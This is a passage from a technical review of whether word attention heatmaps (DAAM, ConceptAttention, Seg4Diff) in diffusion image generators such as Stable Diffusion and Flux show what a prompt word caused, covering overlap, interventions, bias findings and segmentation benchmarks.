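The missing animal could itself cause the overlap. Suppose the model draws a giraffe on a plain and no zebra. The part that best matches "zebra" is probably the giraffe, since everything else is grass and sky. If "giraffe" scores 0.30 on the animal, "zebra" scores 0.05 there, and both score 0.01 elsewhere, their cutoffs are 0.12 and 0.02. Both masks then cover exactly the giraffe, and their IoU is 1, although "zebra" got only a sixth as much attention there. The heatmap that Marcos-Manchón and colleagues made for "mouth" shows that a word can match part of an image without having influenced it at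 all.

Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, argue instead that overlap causes objects to go missing from the image. The scores at each position sum to 1, so a higher score for one word leaves less for the others. They suggest that a position divided between "cat" and "vase" may not develop into a clear part of either. They first ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 190 prompts, each naming two objects, and compared three possible warning signs: weak attention to an object, attention spread over a wide area, and overlap between the two objects' maps. Overlap had the strongest correlation with missing objects.

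One of their overlap measures needs no cutoff. They rescale each map so that its values sum to 1, and then compute

overlap = Σ P₁P₂ / (P₁ + P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two words' values at the same position. The result is 0 if the maps share no positions and 0.5 if they are identical.

A correlation can't settle the direction, so they also intervened. At each of the first 25 of 50 timesteps, they adjusted the latent slightly in the direction that reduces the overlap. In another version, they increased the distance between the maps' centres. They compared both with Attend-and-Excite, an earlier method that strengthens attention to the most neglected object. An automatic question-answering model then checked whether all the objects were present, with these results in percent:

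| Method | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.0 | 15.2 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 76.5 | 52.9 |
| Less overlap | 85.3 | 67.4 |
| Centres further apart | 88.2 | 73.6 |

Human raters judged the objects separately. For prompts with two objects, the share of objects they considered fully present also rose, from 54.7% to 70.2%, when the centres were further apart.

This is good evidence that overlap early in the run doesn't just reflect a mistake that has already been made, but it doesn't isolate overlap as the cause. Adjusting the latent changes the image features, and the maps can separate only if some positions come to match "cat" better and others "vase". Such a latent is already closer to a picture of both objects. Attend-and-Excite also recovers many missing objects, although it doesn't target overlap.

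A cleaner test would change only the attention scores. *SPDiffusion* (2024) comes closer to this with an example from Stable Diffusion XL in which the part of the image that should become a bear also attends to "mouse". When *SPDiffusion* blocks "mouse" in that area, the bear's self-attention no longer draws on the mouse's ears, and the bear keeps its own features. The misplaced attention seems to cause the mixing here, though one example can't show how often this happens.

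The overlap and the error could also have a common cause. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) traces mixed and missing objects to the text encoder. If the encoder gives "giraffe" and "zebra" similar vectors, their keys will match similar positions and their values will supply similar content. The heatmaps would then overlap and the animals would blend, even if neither effect caused the other.

*DiffusionPID* (2024) also studied similar nouns, measuring redundancy, the information about a pixel that two words share. In an image that fuses a cat with an elephant, redundancy is high where their features mix. The overlap between the two words' DAAM heatmaps gave little information about why the model had failed. This comparison relies on visual inspection of example maps, but it fits the idea that overlap can indicate a problem without explaining it.

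### Catching errors during generation

A warning is more useful before the image is finished, because the program can then stop and try another random seed. But some early overlap is normal, so a check at the first timestep would probably reject many good images. In an example from *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025), the maps for a corgi and a teapot start out diffuse and overlapping, then gradually separate as the model places the corgi on the left and the teapot on the right.

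*Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) checks for overlap between objects at timestep 5 of 28. It uses Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer that still confuses similar objects. The program makes a mask for each object and computes the share of that mask that lies inside the other objects' masks. If the mask for "duck" has 50 cells and 15 of them also belong to "goose", the share is 0.3. This exceeds the limit of 0.2, so the program starts again from the same noise and steers "duck" away from those 15 cells. If the share is still above 0.2 when the new run reaches timestep 5, the program abandons the image.

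They tested this on 90 prompts with 100 seeds each, using an object detector to check the results. For prompts with three similar objects, all three appeared in 37.9% of ordinary images. Adjusting the latent to make the maps more consistent and less overlapping raised this to 57.3%, and restarting raised it to 66.7%. Abandoning the images that failed the second check added 1.1 points. With four objects, abandoning them raised the success rate from 52.7% to 60.8%, so the abandoned images must have been worse than average. With two objects, it made no difference. These rates don't show how many good images the check threw away.

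Some objects should overlap, as in "monkey with hat walking". *CoBind* (2026) therefore penalises overlap only between objects that belong in different places. It makes exceptions for phrases such as "person wearing a hat" or "object inside a box". An alarm based on overlap needs the same exceptions, so it must take the prompt's meaning into account.

Newer detectors use a trained network to interpret the maps instead of setting a limit on overlap. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) found that when a prompt named four objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all of them in only 27% of images. However, at least one of 11 seeds succeeded for 80% of the prompts, so it is worth abandoning a bad seed early. Their network takes the cross-attention maps, the text and a forecast of the finished image as input. To make the forecast, the program takes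 the noise that the U-Net predicts at an intermediate timestep, removes it all in one step and decodes the result.

They trained the network on 45,000 generated images. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, it increased the chance of a complete four-object image by 7.85% and cut the time needed to get a complete image by up to 32%. The network used all three inputs together, so we can't tell from these gains how well the maps would work alone.

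*Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses only early attention maps and the timestep to predict how highly an automatic model of human preferences will score the finished image. On 5,000 unseen prompts, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.73 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.76 for Flux at timestep 5 of 25, up from 0.49 and 0.52 at the first timestep. Choosing the most promising of ten seeds raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.82 for Stable Diffusion XL and from 1.02 to 1.06 for Flux.

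Cui and colleagues describe a scattered map, rather than an overlapping one, as the warning sign. When Flux left the building blocks out of a playroom scene, their map was spread widely across the image. Marioriyad's group had found spread less informative than overlap, but they were predicting missing objects in simple two-object prompts, while the newer network predicts overall quality. The two signs may also reflect different failures, since a scattered map suggests that an object has no definite location, and overlapping maps suggest that two objects share one.

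### Changing only the adjective

Tang and colleagues also looked at adjectives that affect more than their nouns. To keep the layout fixed, they reused one prompt's cross-attention maps when they changed the adjective, as Hertz and colleagues had done for editing. They tried three prompts:

- For "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", they changed "rusty" to "metallic" and "wooden". The shed turned grey with the first and wooden with the second.
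- For "a bumpy ball rolling down a hill", they tried "smooth" and "spiky". The bumpy ball lay on rugged ground, the smooth one on flatter ground and the spiky one among blades of grass.
- For "a blue car driving down the streets", they tried "green" and "red". The colour of the street scene shifted too, which they made easier to see by cutting out the car and exaggerating the colours.

The attention maps can't account for these differences, because they were the same for each set of pictures. If each token's score a_k stays fixed and its value vector changes from v_k to v′_k, a cross-attention layer's output at any position changes by

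Σ a_k (v′_k − v_k)

The adjective's effect must therefore enter through the values, which a heatmap doesn't show.

An adjective can also affect the image through other tokens. Changing "rusty" to "wooden" changes the values for the adjective's own token and for the tokens after it, including "shovel", "shed" and the end token. Suppose a position on the shed's wall gives 0.80 of its attention to the start token, 0.02 to the adjective, 0.08 to "shed" and 0.10 to the end token. The start token's value stays the same because it comes before the adjective. If the other three values all shift by the same amount in the same direction, the adjective's own token supplies only a tenth of the change, and its heatmap would be almost dark there even though the word had a clear effect.

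The change could also begin at the shovel and spread to the wall through self-attention and convolutions, which the experiment did not freeze. Either way, a heatmap for "wooden" would not show the whole effect.

These are three hand-picked prompts, and Tang and colleagues don't measure how often or how strongly the background changes. They suggest measuring the extra green around a green car, but give no figures. A useful control would swap another word while keeping the maps fixed, since that might change the background just as much. Tang and colleagues also note that the effect isn't always a fault, because a rusty shovel may well belong in a rusty shed, though the prompt in their example asked for a clean shed.

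### Gender words and the rest of the picture

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, tested single-word changes on a much larger scale. They took captions containing "person" or "people" and made two more versions of each, one with "woman" or "women" and one with "man" or "men". They also used prompts about professions, adding "female" or "male" before the job. This gave about 73,000 sets of three prompts. They generated about 234,000 images from these with each of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, using the same starting noise for the three images in a set.

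Images from the neutral prompts were consistently more similar to the masculine images than to the feminine ones. The difference was already present in the text encoder's vectors. The objects in the pictures also changed with the gender word. Suits and sports players appeared more often with men, and children and food more often with women.

These results don't depend on heatmaps, but Wu and colleagues also used DAAM to examine how the objects that changed were related to the prompt. They made a mask for each noun with τ = 0.35 and used separate models to find and outline the objects in the finished image. If a noun's mask covered more than 70% of an object, they counted the object as guided by cross-attention. For people, the threshold was 25%, because the heatmap may cover only the face while the outline includes the whole body.

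This table shows the five resulting groups. Most of the examples come from the prompt "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime".

| Group | In the prompt | Covered by a noun's mask | Example | Differs by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly guided | Yes | Yes | An umbrella that the prompt mentions | Not in most datasets |
| Implicitly guided | No | Yes | Basket | Yes |
| Explicitly independent | Yes | No | Park | Not in most datasets |
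| Implicitly independent | No | No | Grass | Yes |
| Hidden | Yes | Not found in the image | Daytime | Not in most datasets |

The objects that changed with gender were mainly those the prompt didn't mention. With Stable Diffusion 2.0 and one set of captions, about 73% of the implicitly guided children appeared in feminine images and 27% in masculine ones. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 seeds for a single caption, and both groups of unmentioned objects again differed significantly between genders. They advise users to name the objects they want, because named objects varied less.

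The split between guided and independent objects is less reliable. The basket may lie inside the mask for "picnic" because it looks like part of a picnic, whether or not that word produced it. A nearly flat heatmap also has a large mask, which can make many objects count as guided.

The label "independent" is even more doubtful. The prompts differed only in the gender word, and the initial noise was the same, yet the objects in the implicitly independent group changed. For example, tennis courts and stone buildings were more common with men. The gender word must have influenced these objects somehow, although no noun's mask covered enough of them to count as guidance.

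## Whether a heatmap shows what a word caused

A word heatmap is good evidence that something matching the word appears where the map is bright, but much weaker evidence that the word caused it to appear there. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) reports one of the most direct tests. When Kim and No removed the vectors for all the prompt's words, the images still resembled the originals. When they kept the words and removed the end token and padding instead, the resemblance disappeared. However, they used an unusual kind of prompt, and few researchers seem to have checked heatmaps against interventions.

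### The case for attribution

In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, the prompt can affect the image only through cross-attention, which multiplies each word's vector by its attention score. If the score for "hat" were 0 at some position, the vector for "hat" would add nothing there. Tang and colleagues therefore treat a higher total score as greater attribution, and describe a mask as separating the pixels a word influenced from those it didn't. Edits by Hertz and colleagues also show that changing the scores changes the picture.

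Tang and colleagues reason that if DAAM is accurate, its maps should line up with hand-drawn masks, and they do. But this is evidence of influence only if the maps of words that had no influence would line up less well. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues located a monkey's mouth using a word that wasn't in the prompt. In their larger test, DAAM's masks scored almost the same whether or not the caption contained the object's name. A name missing from the caption can't have influenced the image, though a synonym may have influenced some of them. Comparing maps with hand-drawn masks therefore measures how well they locate an object, but can't show whether the word influenced the image.

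### Scores and values

The score is only one of two factors in what a token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head at one position as

y = Σ_k a_k f_k

where a_k is the score for token k, and f_k is that token's value after the layer's final learned step. They measure the token's contribution by the length of a_k f_k, which is the score times the length of f_k.

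Suppose one token has a score of 0.6 and a value vector of length 1, and another has a score of 0.2 and a value vector of length 5. The first contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the second 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. A heatmap would show the first token three times as bright, although the second adds more to the output. Direction also matters, since long contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel out.

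Within a single attention head, weighting a word's map by the length of its value vector can't change the map's shape. The value depends only on the token, so its length is the same at every image position and timestep, and multiplying by it scales the whole map by the same factor. The weighting can change the shape when a program adds maps from several heads. Suppose a word scores 0.6 and 0.2 at two positions in one head, and 0.1 and 0.3 at the same positions in another. The plain sums are 0.7 and 0.5, so the first position is brighter. If the word's value has length 1 in the first head and 5 in the second, the weighted sums are 1.1 and 1.7, and the second position is brighter.

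Kobayashi and colleagues tested the language model BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's separator token got very high scores but contributed little, because its vectors tended to be shortest where its scores were highest (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their scores were no lower. If the same is true of Stable Diffusion, a heatmap will exaggerate the influence of words such as "a" and "of".

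Stable Diffusion's start token is a similar case. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* reports that in version 1.5 it receives more than 90% of the attention on average, although it comes before all the words and so contains nothing from the prompt. The paper concludes that the token mainly adjusts how much attention is left for the other tokens.

### Words inside other tokens

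The text encoder mixes information between words, so the token for "car" in "a red car" can already contain information about the color. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the padding can contain it too, because CLIP's padding tokens also take in information from the words before them.

Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, tested where the colour comes from in images of phrases such as "blue apple". They encoded each phrase with and without the colour, then replaced some vectors in the coloured version with those from the colourless one. Replacing only the "apple" vector gave an image that still resembled the ordinary "blue apple" image. Replacing only the end-token and padding vectors gave a realistic apple without the blue, even though the vectors for "blue" and "apple" were unchanged. The same happened with a black sheep. These are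 individual examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the swap removes a colour.

Their attention maps also show how heatmaps can miss this. For a prompt with a bird and a car, the two words' maps didn't overlap, but the maps of some padding tokens mixed the two objects. Someone who looked only at the words' heatmaps would see the objects cleanly separated and might not expect the colours to leak. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024) describes such a leak. Restricting each object's attention to its own region did not stop a diamond-like decoration from appearing on an apple, because the end tokens still carried information about both objects.

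Mixing between the words themselves may be less common. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors for one word or phrase, and replaced all the others with padding encoded without the prompt. They then generated an image from the result. If "pool" from "a pool by a table" gives a pool table, its vector must contain something from "table". They found such mixing in 11% of 15,950 pairs of words or phrases. The image generated from "dog" in "a green dog" showed no green.

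These results are mainly for FLUX, whose text encoder lets each word take in information from the words before and after it. An AI model judged the images and agreed with people on only 81% of a small sample for this task, so the 11% is a rough figure. Kaplan and colleagues also tested a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, where CLIP concentrated most of the meaning in one summary token. Much of the prompt's effect in Stable Diffusion may therefore come from a token that isn't a word, so a low rate of mixing between words wouldn't make its word heatmaps more reliable.

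When mixing does occur, a heatmap can attribute a feature of the image to the wrong word. FLUX generated a fashion runway for "a businesswoman on a runway" and an airport runway for "a businessman on a runway". Images generated from only the "runway" vector of each prompt differed in the same way. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced that vector with one encoded without the rest of the prompt, the businesswoman appeared at an airport. A heatmap for "runway" would probably be bright on the runway in both pictures, and it would not show that the other noun had determined which kind of runway appeared.

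### After cross-attention

An area can be dark in the heatmap and still depend on the word, because self-attention and convolutions can pass information from the word between positions. Suppose "red" has a score of 0.20 on a car and 0.01 on the wall behind it. If the next self-attention layer gives the wall 30% of its new information from the car, the wall receives roughly 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 of "red" indirectly, six times its direct share. This estimate ignores the value vectors and everything else in the network.

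The opposite error can occur late in the run, when a word may have a high score but little effect, because DAAM counts the scores from late timesteps in full. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* finds that the prompt has most of its effect while the overall shapes form, and that the later details come mainly from the image itself. Dropping the text from the later timesteps hardly changed the images and saved at least 25% of the computation. Guidance normally needs two passes per timestep, one of them with the prompt, so a 25% saving means dropping the prompt for about half the run.

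### The dispute over attention in language models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention scores in language models often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. They also found very different sets of scores that gave the same prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of the attention scores in trained text classifiers to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. Zeroing the highest score usually had more effect than zeroing a random one. But in models that attended to whole sentences, zeroing the top sentence's score left the classification unchanged in at least 84% of texts.

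Serrano and Smith removed items in order of importance, as ranked by attention or by gradients, until the model's decision changed. A ranking that needs fewer removals is better at identifying what the model relied on. For every model with an encoder that mixed information between words, the texts where gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Stable Diffusion's text encoder mixes information between words, so this result gives a reason to doubt that its heatmaps show what a word caused. However, Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer of fairly simple classifiers, and they warn that models with several attention heads could behave differently.

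Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's finding about gradients but not their argument from alternative scores. Jain and Wallace had changed the scores separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the changed scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention scores. They then used each model's scores to weight the words in a simpler classifier that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.905 with the ordinary scores, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative scores. The ordinary scores therefore contained information about which words mattered. But on one of the four datasets, the alternative scores worked just as well.

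Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) says that neither side of the debate over attention as explanation has definitive theoretical support. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, reject the formal arguments against using attention this way. They isolate the part of the scores that affects the output and report that this part has a causal role in predictions on four language datasets. Their defence doesn't cover raw scores, which can also contain a part with no effect. For example, if two tokens have the same value vector, moving attention from one to the other changes both heatmaps but not the output.

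Tang and colleagues cite Serrano and Smith when discussing their limitations, but defend attention as the most feasible method because gradients take too much computation. That reason doesn't apply to the removal tests, which need no gradients and take only one more run of the model for each word blocked. Their objection that changing the prompt may change the whole image is more relevant here.

### Removing and replacing tokens

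Several researchers have since intervened on the tokens in Stable Diffusion, though usually to answer other questions. In 2024, *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* swapped the end tokens within 1,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair". The images tended to match the prompt that supplied the end tokens, especially in shape, but they still reflected some information from the words.

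Kim and No's 2026 experiments are more detailed. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 458 memorized prompts, which make the model reproduce nearly the same training image whatever the random seed. They changed some of the encoded vectors, generated each image again with ten seeds and compared it with the original. Their similarity measure, which researchers designed to detect copied images, is close to 1 for near-identical pictures:

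| Vectors kept, besides the start token | What replaced the others | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| Words and padding | Zeros | 0.95 |
| End token and padding | Zeros | 0.42 |
| Words and end token | Zeros | 0.07 |
| Words | Zeros | 0.04 |
| End token | Copies of the end token | 0.49 |
| Padding | The average padding vector | 0.50 |

Removing only the end token made almost no difference, because Stable Diffusion 1 uses copies of it as padding. The images kept most of their structure when the words were removed, but had nothing in common with the originals when only the words were left.

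Kim and No's conclusion that the words' vectors contribute minimally is too strong. A similarity of 0.42 is well below 0.95, and also below the 0.5 they require to count an image as a copy, so the words must have contributed something.

The comparison is also uneven, because zeroing the padding affects more than 50 slots, while zeroing the words affects only about 15 to 20, the average prompt length in the two collections Kim and No used. A zeroed token still takes a share of the attention while adding nothing, since its dot product with every query is 0 and e⁰ is 1. Some of the damage may come from giving the U-Net so many vectors unlike any in its training. *Padding Tone* (2025) avoids this problem by replacing tokens with padding encoded without the prompt. The last two rows of the table avoid it too, and they still show a similarity of about 0.5 without any of the words' vectors.

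Words may also matter more in ordinary prompts than in memorized ones. Kim and No changed the padding to exclamation marks and zeroed the end token for 1,500 ordinary prompts. The images still matched their prompts almost as well, with the average CLIP score falling from 0.35 to 0.34. This doesn't prove that the words were enough on their own, because the exclamation marks come after them and can also carry the prompt's meaning. Stable Diffusion 2.1 already pads with exclamation marks, so the results for version 1.4 may not apply to the version 2.0 model that Tang and colleagues used.

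None of these experiments tests whether the changes fall where a word's heatmap is bright. Liu and Zhang removed verbs from a video generator and measured how clearly a motion appeared, while Maliha and Hougen removed words and measured how attention heads responded. *Seg4Diff* (2025) disturbed the attention in a diffusion transformer one layer at a time, which tests the effect of each layer rather than of a word. Comparisons of DAAM with gradient or perturbation maps of the same images are also hard to find.

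A suitable test already exists for models that answer questions about pictures. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) ranks the parts of the input by their attribution scores, divides them into at most 20 groups and perturbs one group after another, starting with the highest, by blurring image regions and replacing words with padding. If the scores are faithful, the model's response should change quickly when the top groups are perturbed and recover quickly when they are restored.

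A test for Stable Diffusion could rank a prompt's words by their average heat over one object, replace them one by one in that order, and count how many replacements it takes to change the object. If replacing words in a random order changed the object just as quickly, the heatmaps would not be showing which words influence it most.

### Inferring and intervening

A heatmap is enough for many purposes, such as drawing a box around a hat or showing that "mouse" matches both an animal and a device. If it uses the original scores instead of a stretched colour scale, it also shows how much weight the word's own token received at each place. But finding out whether "red" in "a red car beside a white wall" turned the wall pink requires an intervention, and the result depends on what is changed.

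Deleting "red" from the prompt also changes the vectors for the later tokens, so it tests the word's total effect. Replacing only the encoded vector for "red" with neutral padding keeps any information about red in the other tokens' vectors. This tests the effect of the word's own token, the only part of its influence that its heatmap could show. If the wall turns white after the deletion but stays pink after the replacement, the colour probably reached it through other tokens.

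Both tests need to compare images made from the same random seed before and after the change, and to repeat the comparison with enough seeds to tell a consistent effect from an incidental rearrangement of the picture. They also need a control, such as deleting "a" or replacing its vector. If deleting "red" changes the wall's colour no more than deleting "a" does, the test gives no evidence that "red" in particular caused the colour.

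## Word heatmaps in diffusion transformers

DAAM can't run unchanged on Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux, because these diffusion transformers have no separate cross-attention layers. The models still contain a lot of information about where objects are. For photographs that show several objects, newer methods use this information to make much better masks than DAAM gets from a U-Net. But some of these methods, including ConceptAttention, make maps for extra words that have no effect on the image, so these maps can show where something is but not what a word in the prompt caused.

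### One attention operation for words and image

A diffusion transformer puts the prompt's tokens and the image positions into one sequence and runs a single attention operation over all of it. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes this design, known as joint attention, as the one modern generators use. The formula is still softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, but Q, K and V now hold a vector for every image position and every token. The table of scores therefore has four parts:

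| | Takes in from image positions | Takes in from tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image positions | Image to image | Image to text |
| Tokens | Text to image | Text to text |

In a U-Net, self-attention computes the image-to-image part and cross-attention computes the image-to-text part. The text-to-image and text-to-text parts don't exist there, because the text encoder finishes processing the tokens before the U-Net starts. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) treats the image-to-text part as equivalent to cross-attention. A program could take the column for "hat" from the image-to-text part in a diffusion transformer and continue as DAAM does, but the heatmap would mean something slightly different.

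Unlike in cross-attention, words in a diffusion transformer compete with image positions for attention. *Seg4Diff* runs Stable Diffusion 3 with a 64×64 grid and 77 text tokens, so each position divides its attention among 4,096 image positions and 77 tokens. An equal split would give the text 1.8% in total. The measured share is much higher, but it can vary between positions. Suppose "hat" gets a quarter of the text's attention at each of two positions. If the first position gives 40% of its attention to text and the second gives 20%, the scores for "hat" are 0.10 and 0.05. The second position looks half as bright, although "hat" has the same share of the text's attention at both.

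The words' vectors also change from layer to layer. Stable Diffusion 1 encodes "hat" once and uses the same vector in every layer. In a diffusion transformer, each layer updates the vector with information from the image and the other words. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that the text vectors therefore contain information about the current state of the image. By the middle of the network, the heatmap for "hat" is computed from a vector that reflects the image as well as the word. This also rules out OVAM's simple way of making heatmaps for new words, because a new word has no vector for the tenth layer until it has passed through the first nine, and adding it to the prompt would change the image.

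Finally, in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, the prompt no longer affects the image only through attention. A CLIP vector that summarizes the whole prompt also directly adjusts the numbers in each layer. Attention maps don't show this effect, so a word could influence the image even if its token's attention scores were zero everywhere.

Since each token now has its own query, each word has two possible heatmaps. One shows how much each image position takes from "hat", as in DAAM, and the other shows how much "hat" takes from each position. In examples from *Seg4Diff*, the first kind covers whole objects, while the second tends to be fainter or cover only parts. The paper's explanation is that only the first kind describes information flowing into the image, which the model has to produce.

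### ConceptAttention

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, handle the changing vectors by sending extra words through the network alongside the prompt. Suppose a picture shows a dog on a lawn, and the user wants maps for "dog" and "grass":

1. The text encoder, T5, turns each word into a vector. These are the concept tokens, and each word must be a single token.
2. At each layer, the program computes queries, keys and values for the concept tokens, using the layer's own weights for text.
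3. The concept tokens take in information from the image positions and from one another. The image and the prompt ignore them, so the picture stays the same.
4. The layer updates the concept tokens just as it updates the prompt's tokens, and passes them on.
5. The program compares each concept token's attention output with the output at each image position, using a dot product. A softmax across the concepts turns the results into shares.
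6. It averages the maps from several layers.

With x for the image positions and c for the concept tokens, steps 3 and 5 are

o_c = softmax(q_c [k_x; k_c]ᵀ) [v_x; v_c]

map = softmax(o_x o_cᵀ)

where the square brackets join two lists of vectors, and o_x holds the ordinary attention outputs at the image positions.

The attention output of a token or position is a weighted average of values. A position therefore scores high for "dog" if their outputs contain similar information, even if the attention weights between them are small. Suppose the outputs for "dog" and "grass" are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the output at a position on the dog is (3, 1). The dot products are 6 and 2, and the softmax gives "dog" 0.98. At a position on the lawn with output (0.5, 1), the dot products are 1 and 2, and "dog" gets 0.27.

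Helbling and colleagues tested this choice on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs that mostly show one central object. Comparing outputs gave an mIoU of 71.0, while comparing queries with keys gave 59.9 and comparing values gave 29.7. Removing attention between the concept tokens lowered the score to 62.0, almost as large a drop as switching from outputs to queries and keys. The researchers suggest that this attention helps make the concepts more distinct and less redundant.

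Because of this attention and the softmax, a concept's map depends on which other words are on the list. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, offer a way to measure such dependence. To find the effect of "grass" on the attribution for "dog", they compare the attribution with and without "grass" and average the difference over different selections of the remaining words. They apply the method to ConceptAttention, among others.

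### Comparison with DAAM

The main benchmark also includes 930 photographs from PASCAL VOC that each contain only one of the dataset's classes. Helbling and colleagues gave the object's name to every method that could use it. DINO, a vision model trained on unlabeled images, doesn't use words. ConceptAttention also got some fixed background words, such as "grass" and "sky". For each method, the researchers counted every pixel above the map's average as part of the object.

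| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation, mIoU | ImageNet-Segmentation, mAP | PASCAL VOC, one class, mIoU | PASCAL VOC, one class, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 78.0 | 45.0 | 83.0 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 88.3 |
| Raw attention, Flux | 59.9 | 87.2 | 54.8 | 89.1 |
| DINO attention | 69.4 | 86.1 | 64.3 | 88.9 |
| ConceptAttention, Flux | 71.0 | 90.5 | 76.5 | 90.2 |

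Flux's raw attention scores lower than DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL in both mIoU columns, so a newer generator doesn't automatically give better heatmaps. ConceptAttention beats DAAM by 6.5 mIoU points on ImageNet-Segmentation and 20.5 on PASCAL VOC, but by only about 2 points in mean average precision (mAP) on each. DAAM's maps therefore rank the pixels almost as well, and most of the mIoU difference comes from converting the maps to masks.

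The background words help with that step. Without the softmax that makes "dog" compete with "grass" and "sky", ConceptAttention scored 65.0 on ImageNet-Segmentation, about the same as DAAM's 64.6. Its outputs are clearly better than raw attention from the same model, which scored 49.9 without the softmax, but this test doesn't show that they are better than a U-Net's summed attention. DINO's 69.4 also suggests that finding the main object in these photographs hardly requires understanding its name.

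The size of DAAM's disadvantage is uncertain too. When *AnchorDiff* repeated the benchmark in 2026, DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 scored 72.1 on ImageNet-Segmentation, up from 47.6, and 63.3 on PASCAL VOC, up from 45.0. ConceptAttention, running on Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead of Flux, scored 71.6 on PASCAL VOC. *AnchorDiff* doesn't explain the change in DAAM's scores, but a 24-point difference for one method on one dataset must come from how the two groups ran or scored it.

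ConceptAttention's advantage is more convincing when a photograph contains several classes and each patch is labeled with the highest-scoring word. Helbling and colleagues report an mIoU on this test of 51.4 for ConceptAttention, 27.0 for Flux's raw attention and 11.0 for DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL.

### The ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 3

*Seg4Diff* keeps the attention scores but takes them from a single layer. In Stable Diffusion 3, the ninth layer stood out because its image vectors grouped by object, while those in most other layers mainly reflected position. Its value vectors for text were also unusually long compared with those for the image, which suggests that the layer puts a lot of text information into the picture.

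The researchers tested whether the layer matters for the result by blurring its image-to-text scores during generation. At each image position, the blur replaces a token's score with a nearly equally weighted average of five neighbouring tokens' scores. For "a brown bird and a blue bear", a position that had mostly attended to "bear" would now spread that attention over "a", "blue" and the tokens after "bear", while its total attention to the text stays the same.

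Blurring the ninth layer produced images that no longer fit their prompts. Blurring other layers caused only minor damage and mostly left the content intact. This is better causal evidence than a good mask because it shows that the match between words and places in the ninth layer affects the image. It doesn't isolate the effect of any single word.

For segmentation, the program adds noise to a photograph and uses the names of the classes it contains as the prompt. It averages the ninth layer's attention heads at one timestep and gives each pixel to the word with the highest score. The heads often cover different parts of an object, such as a bear's ears and legs, so their average covers more of it. There is no further refinement. The scores are mIoU, without a background class:

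| Method | Model | PASCAL VOC | COCO-Object | Pascal Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSegmenter | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 66.4 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 24.2 | 12.4 |
| iSeg | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 82.9 | 57.3 | 39.2 | 24.2 | 24.8 |
| Seg4Diff | Stable Diffusion 3 | 89.2 | 62.0 | 49.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
| Seg4Diff | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 86.1 | 57.8 | 43.4 | 30.7 | 23.8 |
| Seg4Diff | Flux | 83.1 | 50.6 | 38.2 | 23.9 | 17.1 |

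With Stable Diffusion 3, one layer beats both U-Net methods on every dataset. But the newer models do worse, and on four of the five datasets Flux falls behind iSeg, which repeatedly refines the maps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The change of architecture alone therefore can't explain the good results. The ninth layer is best in both Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, but the 12th and 17th stand out in Flux.

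The scores in the first two columns are much higher than they would be in ordinary use, where a method must also recognize the background. When Chakraborty and colleagues ran Seg4Diff with a background class, it scored 46.7 on PASCAL VOC and 31.1 on COCO-Object, about half the published figures. On the other three datasets, where neither evaluation counted the background, their scores were within a point of the published ones.

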